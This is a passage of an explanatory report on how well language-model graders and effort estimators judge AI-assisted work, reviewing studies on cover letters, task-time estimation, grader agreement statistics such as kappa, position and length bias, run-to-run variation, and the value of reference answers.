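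Most of the evidence from hiring suggests that AI makes cover letters less informative about applicants. In Cui and colleagues' data, workers who had tailored their letters well before the AI tool launched gained much less from access to it. They also report that Cowgill's experiment found AI can make screening less accurate. *Labor market signals* (2026), which describes two field experiments with cover letters, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most. Those applicants got no more interviews, however, because the improvements were in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people. Some parts of a letter may therefore remain informative even when others no longer are.

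Cowgill thinks part of the problem is that many tests have a maximum score that too many people can nearly reach, which leaves skilled people no room to improve. Fradkin's example of a better test is a take-home data analysis, where a novice with AI may produce something decent but an expert with AI can do much better. This is a reason for anyone using a model grader to set open-ended tasks and avoid criteria that a single prompt can satisfy. The scores would then better reflect skill, though they would still reveal little about how many hours the work took.

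### Estimating the effort that work requires

Effort required is a more promising target because the same competent person would need the same time to write either of the identical reports, so one estimate can be right for both. The estimator has to specify the person and the tools, since a competent person with a chatbot might need only forty seconds. Researchers usually ask how long an experienced professional would take without AI.

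Most of the research concerns software, where records of working time are easier to find. An early paper, *The standard coder* (2019), introduced a unit called the Standard Coding Hour and valued one sample change to a program at 0.123 hours, or about seven minutes.

*Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024) used experts' opinions instead of recorded time. Ten experienced Java programmers estimated how many hours each of 70 code changes would take them and rated how easy the code would be to maintain. A statistical program, not a language model, then predicted their average answers from features of the code. Its predictions correlated 0.82 with the experts' estimates of the time needed to write the code, 0.86 with their estimates of the time needed to finish and test it, and only 0.30 with their ratings of maintainability. The experts also agreed with one another much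 more about hours than about maintainability, so in this setting the effort required was easier to judge than quality.

Those correlations may overstate how accurate the program is. To test it, the researchers held back one expert's answers at a time, so the program had already learned from other experts' answers about the same 70 changes. It might do worse on code it had never seen. The experts' estimates were also guesses about their own speed, and nobody compared them with measured times.

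Later studies have given language models the same task with varying amounts of information. In a test in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 shortened transcripts of METR staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. GPT-5 had to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful part of the work. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) used complete session records from the company's own coding agent, Devin. The table gives correlations between logarithms, so mistaking one hour for two counts the same as mistaking ten hours for twenty.

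| Study | What the model saw | What its estimates were compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Title and description of the task | Time that developers had recorded | 0.46 |
| METR | Shortened transcript of the session | 34 estimates by staff | 0.83 |
| Cognition | Full record of the session | 233 estimates by users | 0.74 |

GPT-5's higher score in METR's study doesn't show that it estimates better than developers, whose own forecasts reached 0.67 in Anthropic's data, because the two were tested against different targets. The developers were predicting recorded time, while METR and Cognition compared their models with people's estimates of how long work they had done with AI would have taken them without it. Those estimates may be easier to match.

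In a fairer comparison within its own data, Cognition also found that the number of lines changed explained only 27% of the variation in users' estimates. An estimator that saw just the agent's edits did better, and one that saw the whole session did better still. Cognition was testing its own product, but the result is easy to believe because a two-line repair can follow hours of investigation, and a mechanical replacement can change thousands of lines in an afternoon. The finished work is therefore also missing some of the information about how much effort was required.

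An estimate for a single task is rough even when the model has a full record of the work. METR's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human figure, and usually too high. About half of Cognition's were within a factor of two, but only after the company had roughly doubled the model's figures, which were consistently too low. In Anthropic's test, Claude gave short tasks too much time and long tasks too little. In a separate test, Claude's estimates hardly changed when Anthropic reworded the prompt, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, which makes them fairly reliable but not necessarily accurate. Errors in both directions partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, so these methods suit a company adding up a month's work better than a council judging one memo.

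Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoid asking a model for an estimate at all. They infer how long a task would take a person from which AI models manage to complete it, using a method from educational testing. The probability that a model of ability *θ* completes a task of difficulty *b* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The researchers fitted these quantities to a large table of successes and failures. They then used tasks that METR had timed with people to convert difficulty into hours, with a straight line between *b* and the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 took ten minutes, for example, a task of difficulty 2 would take about 51.

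The line explained 81% of the variation in (log) human time on METR's tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the predictions for challenges that at least one model had solved were between half and double the time of the first human team to succeed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which estimated the times from the task descriptions, put the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but overestimated how long they took. On a set of software repairs, their estimates covered too narrow a range, much like Claude's in Anthropic's test. Liu and colleagues' method is more accurate, but it needs many models to attempt the same task and a way to check whether they succeeded, which nobody has for a memo that has just arrived.

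Before AI, an estimate of the effort a piece of work required was also a fair guide to the effort spent on it. If a memo would take a competent person four hours, somebody had probably spent about four hours on it, unless they had copied it. With AI, the two can differ widely. On tasks METR's staff did with Claude Code, the estimated time required was between about 1.5 and 13 times the time they actually spent, depending on the person. METR considers these ratios too high as a measure of productivity, partly because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. But a reader who assumed the time spent equaled the time required could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

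### Evidence from outside the text

To find out how much effort someone spent, a reader needs evidence about how they worked. METR calculated time spent from logs by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message to the agent. Each period counted only once, even if the person had several sessions running. The method leaves out time spent thinking away from the keyboard, and it could count instructions written by one agent to another as a person's typing. METR checked 100 randomly chosen messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes of that kind.

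Edit histories can mislead in a similar way. In 2026 LessWrong, the forum that requires a human to vouch for an AI agent's posts, introduced an editor that regularly saves versions of a draft and also lets an AI agent insert and revise text in it. A history of gradual changes therefore no longer shows that a person made them. Logs are more convincing when someone other than the author keeps them and the author has no reason to inflate them. Both were true of the click records from Freelancer.com, where workers had no reason to inflate the time they took because employers never saw it.

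A reader can also question the author. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* lists live conversations and tests among its remedies for employers. Galdin also suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. The council could ask the memo's author why the costing covers only 40 Sundays. Someone who had thought about the costing could explain the figure or admit the mistake, while someone who had only forwarded a model's answer would probably struggle. Their answers show how well they understand the work more than how long they spent on it, but understanding may be what the council cares about. The disadvantage is that questioning takes up the reader's time, which the proposal was meant to save.

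In 2025 LessWrong told established users who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post. The moderators could not verify from a post how long the writer had spent on it. The policy also prohibited posts that sounded like an AI assistant, and the moderators did judge that. They later wrote that in practice this amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they enforced unevenly.

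LessWrong replaced the guideline in March 2026. Authors must now put text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a block labelled with the model's name, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. Light editing by a model is still allowed. The moderators justify the rule by treating a post as testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes, and an author asked to defend a sentence should not have to reply that a model wrote it and they aren't so sure. On this view, whether the author believes the post matters more than how long they spent writing it.

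Authors' own assurances have not worked well as a substitute. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, had asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some low-effort AI posts then opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. In July 2026 the forum began automatically labelling posts by their score on Pangram, a commercial AI detector. LessWrong's moderators had a similar experience and were surprised by how often even well-regarded users were wrong about whether they endorsed a model's text.

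A detector may be able to show that a model wrote the words, but it does not measure effort. One LessWrong author, Neel Nanda, objected to the new policy because he often dictates a full draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. He feared that he would have to label several widely read posts as a model's work. The moderators replied that the posts were fine and that the detector had given all of them a score of zero. If it had flagged them, the score would not have measured the hours he put in. Someone who types every word can also get a low score without having thought about the text for more than a minute.

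## How well graders match people and correct answers

The proposal's second premise is that a language model can judge quality from the finished work. Researchers usually test this by giving a grader work that people have already judged, or questions with known answers, and counting how often its verdicts match. This percentage can overstate the grader's skill, because two raters will agree on some of the work by chance.

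### Agreement, reliability and validity

Raw agreement is the share of works on which two raters give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that showed how little the copy-editors agreed about slop, removes the part that luck would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept its own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random.

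Suppose two raters compare pairs of memos and agree on 85% of them. If each prefers the first memo half the time, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If they instead screen single memos, each accepting 90%, and again agree on 85%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. As in the earlier example of the inaccurate articles, nearly all the agreement is on work that both raters accepted.

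Kappa can measure a grader's agreement with people, with an answer key or with itself. Comparing a grader with itself tests its reliability, while comparing it with a trusted standard tests its validity. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, 2024) borrow their measure of reliability from psychological testing and treat a grader's repeated verdicts like questionnaire items that all measure one underlying judgement. Other researchers use "reliability" more loosely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy and resistance to bias as parts of it, so "reliable" may mean different things in different papers.

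### Twenty-one graders on three tests

The largest comparison so far comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine developers. Each model graded the same three sets of paired answers:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that human experts had judged by preference.
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.
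- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

RewardBench's standard loading program always puts the chosen answer first, which makes kappa zero for every grader. A grader that picked the first answer 95% of the time would be right 95% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance would also be 95%. Norman and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the order. The table gives kappa for six of the graders.

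| Grader | Released | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) | RewardBench (chosen or rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
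| Range of all 21 | | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.875 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Graders have become much better at recognising correct answers. OpenAI's main models doubled their kappa on JudgeBench in under two years, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer about 96% of the time. These figures may understate the models' ability, because Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning to keep the comparison fair. But JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so its questions may have been in newer models' training data, which could have inflated their scores.

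On MT-Bench, the same three OpenAI models rose only from 0.451 to 0.457, probably because the human experts disagree with one another. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured agreement on the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that at least two people had rated, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for any number of raters. Agreement was 0.478 among people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people. The statistics and samples differ from those in the table, so the comparison is rough, but the best graders of 2026 seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

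A grader can do slightly better than that by siding with the majority, but disagreement among the human raters limits its score, as with the copy-editors. A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence of poor grading, and a better model would have little room to score higher.

Which grader looks best also depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures how often a grader picks the correct answer. A council that chose it because it matched people's preferences would have a grader that is poor at checking staff costs.

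### How much of the agreement is luck?

Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader. They call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, but their figures do not fully support that conclusion. By their account, 85% agreement on MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of about 0.48.

The 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.48 do not fit together. The paper puts chance agreement at one third, because the possible verdicts are A, B and a tie. At that rate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.775, and a kappa of 0.48 requires raw agreement of only about 65%. Ties probably explain the difference, because the agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa seems to cover all three verdicts. If so, about 20 points of the 37-point gap between 85% and 0.48 come from including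 ties, and only about 17 from correcting for chance agreement.

Two other results support this reading. Haldar and Hockenmaier kept ties as a possible verdict and found that GPT-4 matched people 67% of the time. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa, which would be very odd if both statistics covered the same verdicts.

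The advice to report kappa is still sound, but the 85% fairly describes how often a grader agrees with people who have a clear preference. The problems arise mostly when people have no clear preference. The same applies to the well-known 2023 result from Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 matched people more than 80% of the time, since Norman and colleagues adopted the practice of leaving out ties from them.

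### Scoring against a rubric

Pointwise scores need a different measure, because a grader that gives 4 where an expert gave 5 is nearly right. A report from the research institute RAND, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), measures the average distance between graders' and experts' scores as a share of the scale. It evaluates five ways of building a grader on student essays, biology answers and tests for harmful output.

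The simplest method, one prompt with one rubric, worked best, cutting the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Having software optimise the prompt did worse. So did splitting the rubric into separate criteria, which agrees with the earlier finding on news summaries that models often fail to keep narrow criteria apart. In several cases the simple grader was at least as accurate as people without specialist training, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But the comparison with people was a small pilot, and the RAND team advises checking any such grader against subject experts before using it.

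### Position and length

The order of the answers often changed early graders' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, to get two answers of similar quality, and then had graders compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%.

In Norman and colleagues' 2026 data, swapping the order of the answers changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The improvement over the 2023 test is smaller than it looks, because that test used answers that were hard to tell apart. The differences between models are clearer. On JudgeBench, the swap changed 2% of verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 38% from GPT-4o-mini.

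A grader can be very consistent and still have a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the most repeatable verdicts of any grader on MT-Bench, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet it favoured one position about 69% of the time, and on JudgeBench swapping the answers changed 37% of its verdicts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem. A team that only repeated its runs would have chosen Qwen as the most dependable grader, even though it was nearly the worst at finding correct answers. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the bias and needs no human labels.

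Length bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, seems to have shrunk even more. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. In 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every grader).

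That figure is surprisingly low, because fuller answers are often better and even a fair grader might show some correlation with length. But Norman and colleagues used only one grading prompt, and they warn against treating the bias as solved. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that three graders all ranked the model Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. When Ayyagari adjusted for length, the winner depended on the grader and the method of adjustment. A user with many long documents should still test for the bias, for example by padding a few of them.

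### Grading the same work twice

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Above zero, two identical requests can produce different reasoning and then different verdicts.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the ordinary temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the grader's most common verdict for that pair. Each grader gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly a third of the pairs, but on eight pairs more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one. Yagubyan chose pairs of good, closely matched answers, so ordinary work should produce fewer reversals.

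Scores for single answers varied too. Yagubyan puts the margin of error on one score at about 1.2 points out of 10. If the council's grader were equally noisy, a memo that got 8 might well outscore one that got 9 on a second run.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten questions. The grader's majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

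Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not remove it. Yagubyan's average fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. The remaining variation probably comes from the providers' computers, which process many users' requests together and can round numbers slightly differently between runs. Ayyagari ran four graders ten times each at temperature zero, and Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did a similar test with GPT-4.1. The table shows how often two identical runs gave different verdicts.

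| Study | Grader | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% on one benchmark, 9.7% on another |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, reasoning before its verdict | 21.2% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, giving only a verdict | 5.6% |

Yorke's figure for GPT-4.1 is much higher partly because the two models being compared were almost equally good. GPT-4.1's ties changed to a different verdict on 43% of reruns, while its clear wins changed on only about 5%. Yorke also averaged the verdicts from both answer orders, so a small shift in either could turn a tie into a win.

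GPT-4.1's verdicts were far more repeatable when it gave them without reasoning, but the share of ties also rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Much of the gain in repeatability came with this increase in ties, so it does not justify dropping the reasoning.

These reversals matter much less for averages than for single verdicts. Between two of Yorke's runs, 105 of about 500 verdicts changed, but 56 of the changes favoured one model and 49 favoured the other, so the overall score moved by about one point. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in its top three and top five on all ten runs, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its top three about half the time. A company comparing two AI tools over 500 tasks can therefore use a grader that would be too erratic to decide whether one employee's report passes.

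A majority vote over several runs reduces the noise. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, though even 50 were too few for the closest pairs. Voting can also improve accuracy a little. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models check whether summaries were consistent with their articles, and a vote over three runs raised accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. They also report that removing the randomness made the models less accurate, but the losses were under one point, too small to be conclusive.

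Voting cannot correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, or remove disagreement between different graders. In Yorke's study, GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.76 with itself, but kappa between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.44 to 0.55.

### Stress tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND that tests how a grader treats the same content in a different form, which rerunning the grader on the same text cannot show. The tool uses a language model to make altered copies of work with known grades. Some copies change only in line spacing, wording or length, so they should keep their grade. The model rewrites others to break the rubric, and these should lose it. The tool also includes unchanged duplicates, and a person can inspect the copies before they are graded.

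The team tested four graders on student essays, two sets of responses to dangerous requests, and records of AI agents at work. No grader did well on everything, and a higher price did not guarantee better grading. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 agent records that the team had altered to break the rules, while GPT-4o and the much cheaper Llama 4 Maverick each missed 2.

The essay results of Dev and colleagues give little support for their conclusion that layout changes disrupt grading more than wording changes. Graders matched the expected score on 35% to 53% of the essays with altered spacing and 60% of the paraphrased ones, but on only 37.5% of the exact duplicates. Since the duplicates had not changed, most of the failures must come from ordinary inaccuracy on a six-point scale or from random variation. Most tests also used only about ten items. The tool is useful mainly because people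 can run such checks on their own grader and documents, and they should compare every altered copy with an unaltered one.

### A law exam with human and AI candidates

The proposal needs a grader that works on AI-written documents. The best direct test of whether human-written documents can substitute for them comes from German law. In a German law exam, candidates receive the facts of a case and must state the relevant rule, interpret it, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. For *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 15 such cases and selected three per case, one by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a model alone. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing its source, and the author of the case also graded it.

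The main model grader, GPT-5.4-mini, which had a ten-part rubric and a reference solution, did well overall. Its scores correlated 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its kappa with them on pass or fail was 0.60. Its scores were typically about 11 points out of 100 away from the reviewers' average. By comparison, the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores were 24 points apart on average.

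The researchers then tested whether the grader could replace a reviewer. Using the case author's grade as the standard, they compared how close the grader and each of the five people in the reviewing pool came to it. To pass, the grader had to match or beat at least half of them. It matched or beat three of the five on human-written solutions but none on AI-written ones. All six models the team tried as graders did worse on the AI-written solutions.

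The experiment included only 15 AI-written solutions, and because it had five reviewers, the pass rate could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. The main grader's 60% pass rate on human work has a confidence interval of 15% to 95%, so even that success is uncertain. The correlation with reviewers fell less sharply, from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64 on AI-written ones. Some of that drop could be because the AI solutions were closer to one another in quality, which lowers a correlation even when the grader's errors stay the same size.

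Still, the drop is plausible, and it appeared on the criteria that matter most. The grader's correlation with reviewers fell from 0.76 to 0.62 on whether the solution reached the correct result, and by at least as much on knowledge of legal doctrine. A weak student often writes a badly organised answer and also gets the law wrong, so a grader can do fairly well by detecting the bad organisation. But a model can write a well-organised answer based on the wrong rule, so a grader that relies on bad organisation to identify legal errors will be less accurate on AI-written work.

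A good result on human work is therefore not enough to justify using a grader on AI work. Suppose a council tests a grader on old memos by its own staff and finds that it agrees with experts 90% of the time. If the grader agrees with experts on only 70% of AI-written memos, and four in five new memos are AI-written, its overall agreement will be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%. Testing it on more old memos would not reveal this. The council needs experts to grade a sample of the memos it now receives, and it should report results separately for those it knows are AI-written. It should also repeat the test when authors switch to a new model, because a grader that catches one model's mistakes may miss the next one's.

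## Whether a model can grade work it could not do itself

An expert who grades a memo could usually have written it, but a model may have to grade work it could not have produced. A supporter of the proposal can reply that this need not matter, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. How far that is true depends on the kind of work and the information the grader is given.

### When checking is easier than producing

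Sudoku is the clearest example of work that someone can check without being able to do it. Filling in the grid may take an hour, but anyone can check a finished one by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Similarly, a program such as Lean can check a proof it could not have found. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

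Physics has similar cases. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations. One asks for a differential equation whose solution matches a given curve, and no agent found one. But someone with a candidate equation could solve it on a computer and compare the solution with the given curve.

To check a factual answer without a source, a grader has to recall the fact, which is the same task as answering the question. If a memo says that a library opened in 1931, nothing in the sentence shows that the true date is 1913. Chandra and colleagues asked their contributors for problems whose answers were simple to verify but hard to guess, but most of those answers were simple to verify only because an expert had already worked them out, which took about a day in one case.

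A research plan falls somewhere in between. A grader can check that the budget adds up and that the proposed data exist, but can only predict whether the plan will lead to anything interesting. Chandra and colleagues found that the best agent in their study got 49 of the 50 calculations right, but they have also noticed that agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details a physicist might find uninteresting. They could not quantify this impression, and it concerns proposing problems rather than grading other people's. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that calculates well can also tell which plan is worth pursuing.

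### Questions the grader can and cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting question that shows what a grader must do without a reference answer. On 1 April 2023, a business leases some telephones for two years. It pays $3,000 at once, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 the year after that. The task is to work out how the lease affects the 2023 accounts. Under the rule for small leases, the business spreads the $21,000 total evenly over 24 months, so its expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875.

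An answer of $3,000, the amount paid that year, looks reasonable. To reject it, the grader has to apply the rule and do the calculation, which in effect means solving the problem. If the grader would have answered $3,000 itself, it will probably accept the answer.

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 such questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then graded the same answers. The researchers compared each model's grading on questions it had answered correctly with its grading on questions it had not. The table gives kappa with the experts when the grader saw one answer at a time.

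| Grader | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert's reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every grader did worse on the questions it had got wrong, and most did little better than chance on them. Giving the graders the expert's answer largely removed this disadvantage. The mix of right and wrong answers was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the improvement, although hard questions do attract more wrong answers, which can by itself lower kappa. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had also found that a model could accurately grade a question it had got wrong if it had a reference.

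These models are old, but the best graders of 2026 picked the correct answer in about 96% of JudgeBench pairs, so there should be fewer questions they cannot answer. Those questions will tend to be in difficult or specialised work, where readers are also least able to notice a grader's mistake.

Krumdick and colleagues found that the MT-Bench team's remedy, using the grader's own solution as the reference, works only if that solution is right. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, its own solution raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. A better remedy is for a person to check the model's solution before the grader uses it, which is less work than writing a solution. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders reached an average kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and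 0.69 with the experts' answers.

### The perovskite study

The most detailed recent test is in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026). It used 755 questions about published solar cells made with perovskites, a family of materials, such as what the median efficiency of a certain type was or how many papers were above a threshold. The researchers computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, answered every question, which gave 4,530 answers. One system had no sources, four searched the literature and one could query the database.

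Three models graded all the answers under three conditions. In the first, the grader had the computed answer and a rule for how close a figure had to be. In the second, it had the evidence the system had retrieved (up to eight passages of text and, for the database system, its queries and their results). In the third, it had only the question and the answer. The table shows how often the verdict was correct, with kappa in brackets.

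| Grader | Reference answer | Retrieved evidence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.4% (0.98) | 86.1% (0.58) | 84.9% (0.56) |
| Qwen3-14B, run locally | 88.4% (0.67) | 67.7% (0.23) | 55.2% (0.09) |
| Qwen3-8B, run locally | 85.0% (0.62) | 70.5% (0.25) | 49.2% (0.11) |

Only 20.4% of the answers were right, so a grader that rejected everything would have been 79.6% accurate. Claude beat that by about five points without a reference, while both local models fell well below it. With the reference, the smallest model was as accurate as Claude was without one.

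Without a reference, the models' verdicts are less reliable in practice than their error rates suggest. Claude accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones, but wrong answers were so common that only about 62% of those it accepted were right. Of the answers Qwen3-14B accepted, about 25% were right, hardly better than picking answers at random. Qwen3-14B had also written the answers it was grading, which may have made its results worse.

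Qwen3-14B ranked the system with no sources first, although that system was right only 4.2% of the time. Claude, given the retrieved evidence, put the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, very close to the true 20.4%, but only because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happened to cancel out. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports leniency like Qwen3-14B's in a test of 12 graders on ordinary chatbot answers. Without a reference, their scores bunched near the top of the scale because most answers look good in isolation.

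The retrieved passages hardly helped Claude because they could not settle most of the questions. Eight passages cannot establish a median that depends on hundreds of papers. On comparisons and trends, Claude's kappa was no higher than 0.09 without a reference and at least 0.90 with one. Passages also helped little with questions about single papers, where Claude accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers without them and 30.0% with them. A paper may report the efficiency of its best cell alongside those of several controls, and an excerpt does not always show which cell each figure belongs to.

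Evidence helps a grader far more when it contains the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a user who asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its sources did not give enough information. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When it was also given the sources, it found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

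The same paper compared three graders whose prices differed at least tenfold on a set of fact-checking tasks. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty statements flagged and the share of sound ones left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The highest score without the source was 0.587, and the lowest with it was 0.775. In another test, a small model that can only decide whether one statement follows from another, and so could not have written the answers, found about as many errors as a full language model, with a quarter fewer false alarms. Checking an answer can therefore be much easier than producing one when the grader has the right source, though the small model was close to guessing on summaries that reworded their source.

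Han and colleagues conclude that grading in the physical sciences requires reference answers computed from measurements. Their evidence supports this for statistics drawn from many papers, which nobody could know from memory. It is less relevant to derivations and calculations, where the grader can work through the steps itself.

### Worked solutions, rubrics and example essays

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared the marks that five models and three people gave to GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, which involved calculations and explanations. All five models were newer than GPT-3.5. Without the official solution, the models' average mark typically differed from the human average by 12.7% of the available marks. With the solution, the difference fell to 8.3%.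 The corresponding figure for a single human marker was 5.1%.

The researchers also gave the models deliberately spoiled solutions, for instance with a sign changed or the result multiplied by ten. The error rose to 31.6%. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that human graders had marked fully correct. The models still ranked the answers in roughly the right order (the rank correlation was 0.77, down from 0.85 without any solution), but a user who relied on the marks would have been badly misled.

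Giving the models a correct solution also changed the kind of mistake they made. Without one, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that human graders had marked zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool, and the answer included the weight of the water but not the air pressing down on it. With the official solutions, the number of answers that all five wrongly passed fell to 2, but the number that all five wrongly failed rose from 9 to 12. Some correct answers were rounded or phrased differently from the official solution, and seeing that solution seems to have made the models less willing to accept them.

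The same imbalance appears in law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts with people's on legal questions that had an official answer. They agreed 88.3% of the time. The grader rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one they rejected in only 0.9%. This imbalance is preferable for a council that sends every rejected memo to a person, since a wrong rejection takes some staff time and a wrong acceptance may cost thousands of pounds. A wrong rejection does much more harm to a student whose mark is final.

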